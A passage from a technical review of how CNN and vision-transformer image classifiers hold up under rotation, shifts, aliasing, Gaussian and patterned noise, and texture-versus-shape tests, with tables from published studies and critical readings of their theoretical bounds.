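The classic experiment is older than vision transformers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested CNNs on rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture (24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide). A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

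u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts. Most new positions fall between grid points, so the program blends neighbouring pixels, and it fills the empty corners with black.

Each change is defined by only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so an exhaustive search is feasible. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per picture. The worst-case column below counts a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The network is a ResNet-50 that scored 76.0% on unaltered ImageNet pictures.

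| Allowed change | One random setting | Worst setting on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A random change lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and the worst one lowered it by about 45. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8% in the worst case. Lost picture content does not explain these results. Engstrom and colleagues padded the ImageNet pictures with a black border so that nothing left the frame, and trained a network on padded pictures. Worst-case accuracy was 15.4%, even lower than without the padding.

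The grid can also miss a damaging angle between two of its points, a gap that verification methods such as GeoRobust try to close.

The usual attack using small pixel changes follows the gradient, adjusting the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to the rotation angle and the shifts, taking 200 steps from a random start. Accuracy fell only to 63.1%, about the same as under a single random setting. Taking the worst of ten random settings lowered it to 47.8%.

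The gradient attack failed because the error, plotted against angle and shift for individual pictures, has many low peaks and some flat stretches. An attack that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, even if a much higher one lies 10° away. Attacks that change individual pixels can move in many more directions, and in earlier experiments their separate runs ended at similarly high errors. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so it may misclassify a picture at 6° and 14° but not at 10°.

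This matters for any Lipschitz argument based on measured slopes, because a small slope at 0° is weak evidence about what happens at 20°. However, the hills do not show that the output jumps, since a smooth function can have many peaks.

Some pictures are much more vulnerable than others. If every picture had the same independent chance of failing under each random setting, only about 1% would be classified correctly in all ten tries, far below the measured 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures fail at only a few settings, while a sizeable minority fail on a fifth of the grid or more.

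Training against small pixel changes did not make networks robust to rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on worst-case changes to individual pixels had 6.0% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, such training reduced worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. A network can therefore be stable under small pixel changes and still fail when the picture is rotated, because even a modest rotation usually changes the pixels far more.

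### ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 under the same changes

In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) tested a CNN (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on all 50,000 ImageNet test images, with the same transformations applied for both. The two models are easy to compare because their accuracies on the unaltered images are nearly equal, at 76.1% and 76.6% respectively. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

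| Change | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 5° | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Rotation by 25° | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Rotation by 45° | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Rotation by 90° | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Shift to the right by 10% of the width | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shift to the right by 25% of the width | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.2 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
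| Gaussian noise, level 0.4 | 54.2 | 34.0 |

(The noise level is a standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1. Maheshwari's tables label it a variance, but the description of the method calls it a standard deviation.)

The transformer lost more than the CNN at every rotation angle from 10° upwards, but much less under noise. No single sensitivity score, such as a global Lipschitz constant, could express both results.

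The networks are almost 10 points apart at noise level 0.2, but only 1.4 points apart at 45° of rotation. Making the CNN deeper had a larger effect at 45°, where ResNet-152 lost 12.4 points, 2.9 fewer than ResNet-50. The networks' training also differed, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence about the merits of convolution and attention.

The shift results are the most awkward for the CNN, because convolution is supposed to make a network insensitive to an object's position. ResNet-50's performance fell as much as the transformer's when the image moved sideways by a tenth of its width, and slightly more when it moved by a quarter. Such shifts may push part of the object out of the frame, but that affects both networks.

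### Newer networks

Keremis, Vrochidou and Papakostas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models*, tested thirty models on blur, noise, rotation and scale. Only ten of the thirty are classifiers; the others locate objects or outline them. The classifiers received 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five per class. These are the accuracies of six of them:

| Classifier | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
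|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (CNN) | 84% | 81% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 82% | 79% | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| DeiT-Base (transformer) | 81% | 79% | 65% | 62% | 65% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 81% | 73% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 77% | 64% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| MobileNetV2 (CNN) | 73% | 55% | 42% | 47% | 50% |

The best CNN and the best transformer are practically tied, and each does far better than older models in its own family. DeiT-Base, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently, lost 2 points at 30°, while ViT-B/16 lost 8. ViT-B/16 also lost less than ResNet-50 here, the opposite of Maheshwari's result. Which family handles rotation better evidently depends on the particular networks and on how the tester rotates the pictures.

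Keremis and colleagues enlarged the canvas to fit the rotated picture. A square picture turned by 30° or 60° needs a canvas 1.37 times as wide, so once the result is scaled back to the network's input size, the object is about 27% smaller and has black triangles around it. Rotations of 90° and 180° cause neither change. The intermediate angles therefore test rotation, shrinking and an unfamiliar border together, which may be why several classifiers did no better at 60° than at 90°.

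Many recent systems use a vision transformer only to turn the picture into a vector, which a language model or another program then interprets. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured how similar these vectors were before and after rotation, using the cosine of the angle between them. For all the encoders tested, the vectors stayed similar at rotations up to 30°. At larger rotations similarity fell, fastest for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and more slowly for SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. These results show that rotation changes the vector, but not whether a classifier using it would change its answer.

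### What convolution guarantees, and how aliasing breaks it

A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, and invariant if the output does not change. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so moving the picture three pixels to the right moves the map of filter responses three pixels to the right, except near the border. Many CNNs then average the last map over all positions, which discards the location and, in theory, makes the scores invariant to shifts.

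None of this applies to rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges gives almost no response after a quarter turn makes those edges horizontal. Another filter may respond instead, but the later layers weight its output differently. Rotation-equivariant networks have a built-in link between the two filters, but standard CNNs do not, so they have to learn any tolerance of rotation in training.

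Even for shifts the guarantee fails in practice, mainly because of aliasing, the error by which detail too fine for the sampling grid reappears as false coarse detail. It arises as follows:

1. To save computation, some layers keep only every second value in each direction. ResNet-50 does this five times, which reduces a grid of 224 by 224 to one of 7 by 7.
2. Suppose that a row of filter responses alternates: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping every second value gives 0, 0, 0.
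3. Move the picture by one pixel, and the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The same layer now gives 1, 1, 1.
4. The next layer receives a uniformly dark region in one case and a uniformly bright one in the other. The stripes have vanished, and no later layer can tell that the difference came from a one-pixel shift.

A grid with f samples across the picture can represent waves of up to f/2 cycles. A finer wave of n cycles, where n is between f/2 and f, gives the same samples as a wave of n − f cycles. With 8 samples, a wave of 7 cycles appears as one of −1 cycle, a single broad wave that runs backwards. If the real pattern moves right by 1% of the picture's width, the false one moves left by 7%.

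Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, put a number on the damage. For a horizontal shift, the squared error that aliasing introduces is

(2π)² Σ H² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where the sum runs over all the waves in the signal, H is a wave's strength, n is its true number of horizontal cycles and Alias(n) is the apparent number. Waves that the grid can represent contribute nothing. The wave in the example contributes (−1 − 7)² = 64 times its squared strength, before the factor (2π)².

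Aliasing can occur even when the grid stays the same. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave, leaving sharp corners that contain much finer waves, some too fine for the grid to represent. Moving the picture by whole pixels does not reveal this error, because a ReLU acts on each value separately and its output moves by the same amount. The error appears when parts of the picture move by a fraction of a pixel, as almost all of them do during rotation.

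Vision transformers have the same problem. They cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which amounts to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time and so samples the image very coarsely. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) notes that small shifts can change a transformer's output considerably, and that an existing fix for whole-pixel shifts fails for fractional ones.

### Measuring sensitivity to an infinitesimal turn

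Gruver and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect these errors and trace them to particular layers. They used the Lie derivative, which is the rate at which a function departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. Let T_t rotate a picture, or a map of filter responses, by the angle t. The Lie derivative of f at the picture x is

𝓛f(x) = lim (t → 0) [T₋ₜ f(T_t x) − f(x)] / t.

The Lie derivative compares the output of f for the original picture with its output for a slightly rotated picture, after rotating that second output back. If f is equivariant, the difference is zero. The final scores have no spatial layout to rotate back, so their Lie derivative is the rate at which each score changes with the angle. The parameter slope of the margin at 0° is then the rate for the winning class minus the rate for the class with the next-highest score.

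The local equivariance error summarises this for a whole set of pictures:

LEE(f) = average of ‖𝓛f(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

This measure is an average, so it gives no upper bound on the slope for any one image. It also describes only the start of the rotation, which can reveal little about larger angles because error can rise and fall along the way, as the curves plotted by Engstrom and colleagues show. Gruver and colleagues did check shifts of up to 10 pixels with other measures and found similar trends.

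The advantage of the Lie derivative is that it obeys a chain rule. If a network applies h and then f, with J_f as the Jacobian of f, then

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = (𝓛f)(h(x)) + J_f · (𝓛h)(x).

Each layer adds an error of its own, and the later layers amplify or shrink it. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the network's total error into one contribution per layer. (The contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the total.)

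On 100 ImageNet test images, most of the CNNs' error under shifts came from downsampling layers and non-linearities such as ReLU. In the vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which turns image patches into vectors. Layer normalisation, attention and the small networks that process each patch's vector contributed about equally to the rest.

For ResNet-50, the split was almost the same under rotation and scaling as under shifts. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause in every case. This is less certain for rotation, because an oriented filter breaks rotation equivariance even without aliasing. Aliasing also cannot be the main reason for the losses at large angles. A quarter turn maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself, without blending neighbouring pixels, yet Maheshwari's ResNet-50 lost 26 points under that rotation. Oriented filters and training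 on upright objects explain that loss better.

Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and networks that use neither convolution nor attention. More accurate classifiers had smaller errors under shifts, rotation and shearing. At equal accuracy, CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly. Many transformers were more shift-equivariant than many CNNs, even though only the CNNs are designed for this. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than an anti-aliasing filter did.

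This finding fits Maheshwari's test, where ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 had similar losses at 5°. It does not show that equivariance makes a classifier accurate, since large size and good training data could produce both. Learned equivariance to shifts also carries over imperfectly to new images. Both CNNs and transformers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in ImageNet.

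A transformer can learn to ignore rotation almost completely if it is trained on suitable examples. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on digits rotated to every possible angle, and it misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Networks with rotation built into their design had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, found a clearer difference between the families in the intermediate layers. They applied random rotations of up to 15°, with small shifts and changes of scale, and scored each layer from 0 to 1 on equivariance and invariance. The equivariance score is high if a linear formula can recover the original spatial pattern from the transformed one. The invariance score is high only if the pattern has not moved.

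In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, while invariance dipped in the middle layers and then rose to 0.14 in the last layer. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller CNN, reached an invariance of 0.28. In ViT-B/16, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. But Lin and colleagues left out the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches and that such a transformer usually uses to compute its scores. A transformer's scores can be stable even when its patch vectors encode where everything is, so these results do not contradict the comparison of 410 models.

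### How position encodings react to rotation

Attention on its own ignores the order of the patches, so shuffling them gives the same outputs in shuffled order. A vision transformer therefore needs a position encoding. In the original design, this is a learned vector for each grid position, added to the vector of the patch there.

In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) trained small transformers with and without positional encodings, then shuffled the patches of test pictures while leaving the encodings in place. In the networks with encodings, the vectors at neighbouring positions still resembled each other, even though the patches there no longer belonged together. The resemblance disappeared in the networks without encodings.

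Rotation creates a milder version of this mismatch. The encodings stay fixed when the picture turns, so a bird's head comes with the encoding for a different position than usual. The patch borders also cut the head differently, and the head is tilted within each patch. *ViT-VS* (2025), a study of robots that steer by camera, attributes the problem to both the fixed encodings and the division into patches. Its remedy is to try four quarter turns and keep the one that best matches the target picture.

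Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, studied an alternative that uses no coordinates. It computes how similar each patch's vector is to every other patch's, giving a table S with entries S_ij = κ(x_i, x_j), and then derives the encoding from that table with a further function Φ. They prove that if X contains the N patch vectors and R rotates them, the encoding changes by at most

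2 · L_Φ · L_κ · √N · ‖RX − X‖,

where L_Φ and L_κ are the Lipschitz constants of the two functions. For small angles, the bound is proportional to the angle. The proof assumes that the patch vectors have limited length, that both functions are Lipschitz on such vectors, and that no normalisation step divides by a number close to zero.

The test compared two versions of a small four-layer transformer. Both were trained only on upright images, and they differed only in their position encoding.

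| Test pictures | Rotation | Similarity-based encoding | Learned encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows, 4 directions | 10° | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| Arrows, 4 directions | 25° | 82.5% | 33.5% |
| Digits, 10 classes | 15° | 86.2% | 66.3% |
| Digits, 10 classes | 45° | 31.5% | 12.0% |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 15° | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 30° | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| Simple shapes, 4 classes | 15° | 97.3% | 76.8% |
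| Simple shapes, 4 classes | 45° | 63.5% | 69.8% |

The similarity-based encoding did better on all four collections at small rotation angles, often by a wide margin, but did worse on clothing and simple shapes at larger angles.

The bound does not explain the results, although Santomauro and colleagues present them as support for it. A learned encoding is the same for every picture, so it does not change when the picture rotates. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero, which makes it perfectly stable under the theorem, yet it does harm because it stays fixed while the contents move. The theorem also rotates the patch vectors themselves, which have 256 dimensions in these networks, whereas rotating a photograph re-cuts the patches and changes their vectors in a more complicated way. Nobody has estimated L_Φ and L_κ for these networks, and a bound on the encoding does not by itself bound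 the scores. The experiment is useful evidence about small networks trained without rotated pictures, but it does not establish the Lipschitz assumption in the proof.

Evidence from larger transformers suggests that position encodings are only part of the problem. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well frozen networks outline objects, scoring the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced DINOv2's score from 0.762 to 0.456, and that of a version without position encodings from 0.757 to 0.436. When the rotation maps whole patches onto whole patches, their new arrangement does not affect a transformer without position encodings. That version's drop must therefore come from the contents of each patch, which are also rotated.

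Removing the encodings from a trained network did not help either. In Lin and colleagues' test, average equivariance fell from 0.56 to 0.47 and invariance stayed at about 0.05. Mannes found that networks trained without the encodings were much more fragile under heavy JPEG compression.

### When the answer ought to change

Complete invariance to rotation would be a mistake for some pictures. A 6 turned by 180° is a 9, so a classifier that ignored rotation could not tell them apart. It also could not do the arrow test, whose four classes differ only in direction.

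Suppose a digit classifier gives an upright 6 a margin of 5. Rotating the image by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, and to label it correctly, the classifier's margin for the class "6" must fall below zero somewhere along the way. The parameter slope therefore cannot be zero throughout, but it can be small, since a steady loss of slightly more than 0.028 per degree is enough. This means a classifier can label both digits correctly if its slope is limited, but not if it is fully invariant to rotation.

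Photographs of ordinary scenes also have a right way up. In Maheshwari's test, flipping the pictures upside down lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 24.6 points and ViT-B/16's by 29.6, while mirroring them left to right lowered each model's accuracy by about 0.2 points or less. A mirrored street is as plausible as the original, and standard ImageNet training includes mirrored copies, but upside-down streets are rare. Using the upright position as evidence is reasonable for a camera on a level mount, but it is a fault for microscope slides or satellite pictures, which often have no natural top.

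## How do the classifiers respond to noise and to altered texture?

"Texture noise" can mean fine-grained variation added to pixel values, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, or a change to the surface of the objects, such as a cat edited to have an elephant's skin. Vision transformers often lose less accuracy than older CNNs under added noise. Researchers still disagree about whether CNNs rely too heavily on surface texture, because the main tests for this produce different results.

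### Resisting one kind and failing the other

A simple program could tell cats from elephants by averaging the brightness of the animal's body and answering "elephant" if the result is dark. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts an average over 10,000 pixels by only about 0.001, so it almost never changes the answer. But the program would mistake a cat with dark elephant skin for an elephant.

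The second program finds the animal's outline by subtracting neighbouring pixels. Changing the skin texture inside the outline doesn't move the outline. Noise, however, adds a random error of about 0.14 (0.1 × √2) to each difference, which is enough to hide an outline with a contrast of 0.1.

Trained networks show a milder version of this trade-off. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained on differently altered pictures. Those that favoured shape over texture were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that pre-training on edge maps made networks favour shape without consistently making them more robust to corruptions.

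Noise and altered texture also differ in pixel distance. The distance for noise depends on its strength and the size of the picture, but for a new surface it depends on what the picture shows. If the surface covers half of a 224-by-224 picture and typically differs from the old one by 0.2, the distance is about 55. A surface change also usually has no transformation parameter, so a parameter slope cannot describe it.

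### Which models withstand Gaussian noise?

In Maheshwari's test, ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy under noise than ViT-B/16 did, but the two networks differ in too many ways to identify the cause. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) looked for the design details that affect noise resistance. They tested 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library of image models, on ImageNet pictures with and without Gaussian noise. The noise was heavy. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 0.44, which moves a 224-by-224 picture an L2 distance of about 78 to 171 before clipping.

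The models were ranked by accuracy on clean images and again by accuracy under noise, and a rise in rank from the first list to the second was treated as a sign of robustness. Models tended to rise if they had large patches or a low input resolution. Vision transformers with ordinary supervised training on labelled images rose more than CLIP transformers. In separate experiments on CNNs, average pooling did better than max pooling.

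Changes in rank can mislead, however. These three transformers have the same size, resolution and training recipe, and differ only in the size of their patches:

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | With noise | Points lost | Rank, clean to noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 145 to 118 |
| 16 × 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 257 to 192 |
| 32 × 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 719 to 392 |

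The model with the largest patches climbed 327 places in the ranking, but it started at 719, so it had far more room to climb than a model that started at 145. It still lost the most accuracy of the three models and finished last among them. The study also compares seven pairs of transformers that differ only in patch size, 16 or 32 pixels. In all seven pairs, the model with smaller patches was more accurate under noise. The model with larger patches lost less accuracy in four pairs, by less than 2 points each time, and more in the other three. These results therefore give no reason to prefer large patches for noisy images.

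There is better evidence that lower input resolution helps under noise. In 12 pairs of models that differ in input resolution, the higher-resolution model was always more accurate on clean images, but the lower-resolution model was more accurate under noise in nine of them. The largest difference was in a very small transformer, which scored 40.3% under noise at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384.

### What averaging does to noise

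Kim, Kawano and colleagues explain the effects of patch size and resolution by averaging. The derivation is short for a filter that takes a plain average:

1. A filter with weights w_i turns independent noise of standard deviation σ into a random error with variance σ² Σ w_i².
2. A filter that averages a block of k by k pixels has k² weights, each equal to 1/k².
3. The sum of the squared weights is k² · (1/k⁴) = 1/k², so the variance of the error is σ²/k².

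Doubling k from 16 to 32 therefore cuts the noise variance to a quarter and its standard deviation to half. The same rate holds for a wider class of smoothing filters. Smoothing a picture and then shrinking it has a similar effect. Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise variance in each remaining pixel, if the noise was there beforehand.

The proof assumes that the filters in the network's first layer, called the stem, smooth their input. Kim, Kawano and colleagues checked this assumption on two standard smoothing filters, but a trained stem also contains filters that respond to edges and fine detail. The stem of ViT-B/16 doesn't have to average anything, because it turns the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and can pass on all the information, including noise. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the stem has to compress 3,072 values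 into the same 768 numbers, and it may discard some useful detail along with the noise. This would fit the lower accuracy of the large-patch models.

The theory has more support in CNNs. When the same researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller photo datasets, larger stem filters and lower resolutions both improved accuracy under noise.

### Average pooling and max pooling

Many CNNs shrink their maps of filter responses by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with a single number. Average pooling takes the mean, and max pooling takes the largest value. Suppose a window contains k clean values, S_1 to S_k, and each receives independent noise η_i with standard deviation σ.

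For average pooling, the error is (1/k) Σ η_i. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ²/k, so larger windows suppress more noise.

Max pooling produces values that are too high on average. Let S_m be the largest clean value. The noisy maximum is at least S_m + η_m, and since η_m averages zero, the noisy maximum averages at least S_m. It averages more whenever noise can lift another value above that one. The bias is greatest if all the clean values are equal, because max pooling then simply picks out the largest noise value. These are the results for that case:

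| Window | Average pooling, mean squared error | Max pooling, mean error | Max pooling, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3 × 3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
| 4 × 4 | 0.06σ² | 1.77σ | 3.41σ² |

If four values are all 0.5 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, average pooling gives 0.5 with a typical error of 0.05, while max pooling gives about 0.60 on average. If instead one clean value is so much larger than the others that noise never changes which is largest, max pooling returns that value plus its noise, with no bias and a mean squared error of σ².

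Average pooling and max pooling also have different Lipschitz constants. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length ‖η‖₂ changes the mean of k values by at most ‖η‖₂/√k, so the constant for average pooling is 1/√k. The constant for max pooling is 1, because changing only the largest value changes the output by the same amount. For a 2-by-2 window, average pooling is therefore half as sensitive as max pooling in the worst case.

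Kim, Kawano and colleagues tested this by changing the pooling in the stem of ResNet-50. They also tried nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one fixed value from each window. The table gives test accuracy under noise with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.22.

| Photographs | Max pooling | Nearest-neighbour pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Varied objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
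| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling did best on all five collections, although its lead on birds is within the variation between training runs. In a closely related network, it changed accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points in either direction.

The theory predicts the other comparison less well. On uniform patches, nearest-neighbour pooling has a mean squared error of σ², well below that of max pooling, yet the two had similar accuracy on most of the collections. Nearest-neighbour pooling causes aliasing, which may cancel its advantage. One layer's error is at best a rough guide to the whole network's accuracy.

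The argument for averaging also applies to Poisson noise, the grain in photographs taken in dim light. Max pooling is especially unsuitable for noise that turns scattered pixels fully white, because one white pixel sets the output for its whole window.

### Does the normalisation bound explain the weakness of CLIP models?

The numbers by which a classifier divides the colour channels when it normalises its input affect its Lipschitz bound. (In this passage σ means such a divisor, not the strength of the noise.) Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network with respect to its normalised input. A perturbation η of the pixel values reaches the network as η/σ, so

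‖F(x + η) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖η/σ‖₂ ≤ (L/σ_min) · ‖η‖₂,

where σ_min is the smallest of the three divisors. CLIP models divide by 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276, whereas many supervised transformers divide all three channels by 0.5. The bounds are L/0.261 = 3.83L and L/0.5 = 2L, so the CLIP bound is 1.91 times as large. At the same margin, the certified radius would be 52% as long.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues present this as the reason CLIP transformers perform poorly under noise. The inequality is correct, but the explanation has several problems.

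The comparison uses the same L for both networks, although training can change it. Suppose a network that divides by 0.5 has a first-layer weight w, so it multiplies the pixel value by w/0.5, or 2w. A network that divides by 0.26 multiplies the pixel value by the same amount if its weight is 0.52w, and its bias terms can absorb the different mean. Its L is then 0.52 times as large, which cancels the increase from normalisation. The factor of 1.91 therefore applies if someone changes the divisor and leaves the weights alone, but not necessarily to two networks that were each trained with their own divisor.

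Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the picture's contrasts by the same factor as the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore stays the same, and the margin may grow along with the disturbance. We can't tell from an upper bound on the change in the scores whether the margin or the disturbance grows more.

The weakness of CLIP pre-trained models to noise is smaller than their drop in rank suggests. Among eight ViT-B/16 models, the four with CLIP pre-training fell 74 to 158 places in the ranking under noise, while the four supervised ones rose 65 to 375. But the CLIP models scored 67.1% to 71.2% under noise, better than two of the supervised models, which scored 60.9% and 62.2%. Noise lowered the CLIP models' scores by 14.9 to 18.2 points and the supervised models' scores by 10.6 to 20.9.

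In the most informative test, Kim, Kawano and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers on photographs of cats and dogs, once with the CLIP constants as divisors and once with 0.5. Using 0.5 raised accuracy under noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points for six CLIP transformers, but by at most 1 point for two supervised transformers. If L stays fixed, L/σ_min changes by the same factor of 1.91 for every model, so it cannot explain such different results.

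Input scale clearly matters when people fine-tune CLIP models, but it may work by improving the training rather than by reducing worst-case sensitivity. On photographs of aircraft, changing the constants raised one CLIP model's clean accuracy from 61.9% to 73.4% and its accuracy under noise from 49.1% to 66.0%. Because clean accuracy rose so much, the change probably improved the fine-tuning in general. Measuring each network's Jacobian norm before and after the change would show whether sensitivity also fell.

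### Patterned noise

Procedural noise is a pattern that a program generates from a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as the spacing and direction of its waves. Computer artists use it to imitate wood, marble and clouds. Its neighbouring pixels have related values, so averaging removes much less of it than of noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels reduces independent noise to about 6% of its strength, but leaves about 90% of a wave that repeats every 64 pixels.

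Some of the wave patterns of Yin and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, whereas Gaussian noise at level 0.1, which moves a picture further from the original, lowered it by only about 8 points in Maheshwari's test. The formula for these patterns has so few adjustable numbers that an attacker can also search for a damaging pattern without knowing the network's gradients, much as Engstrom and colleagues searched for damaging rotations.

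### The cue-conflict experiment

In the best-known experiment on altered texture, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another to test which determined a classifier's answer (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*). A ResNet-50 classified their image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 63.9% confidence.

The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 texture pictures, three per category. A texture picture might show a patch of fur or many bottles side by side. All four CNNs tested had classified all of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer program then produced 1,280 combined images. The program keeps the layout of one picture while matching the statistics of a network's filter responses to those of another picture.

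People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these were the shares:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

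The CNNs were also much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues gave less weight to that result, because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

Training on stylised pictures raised the share of ResNet-50's decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%, so a preference for texture is not a fixed property of convolution. Vision transformers scored higher on shape from the beginning. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) found that ResNet-50 relied on shape much less than a small vision transformer did. For several years, researchers usually concluded that CNNs recognise textures and that people, and to some extent transformers, recognise shapes.

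### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills more of the picture than the object does. The icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

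Their main objection is that when two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it relies mostly on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while mostly preserving edges, weakened the texture. Converting the picture to grey removed the colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the classifiers and the people kept.

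| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
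| DeiT-Base (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and nearly three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such CNNs depend mainly on local shape. The pattern was similar on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

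The treatments differ in strength, though. By the study's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the fine texture, while shuffling on a 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape information. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

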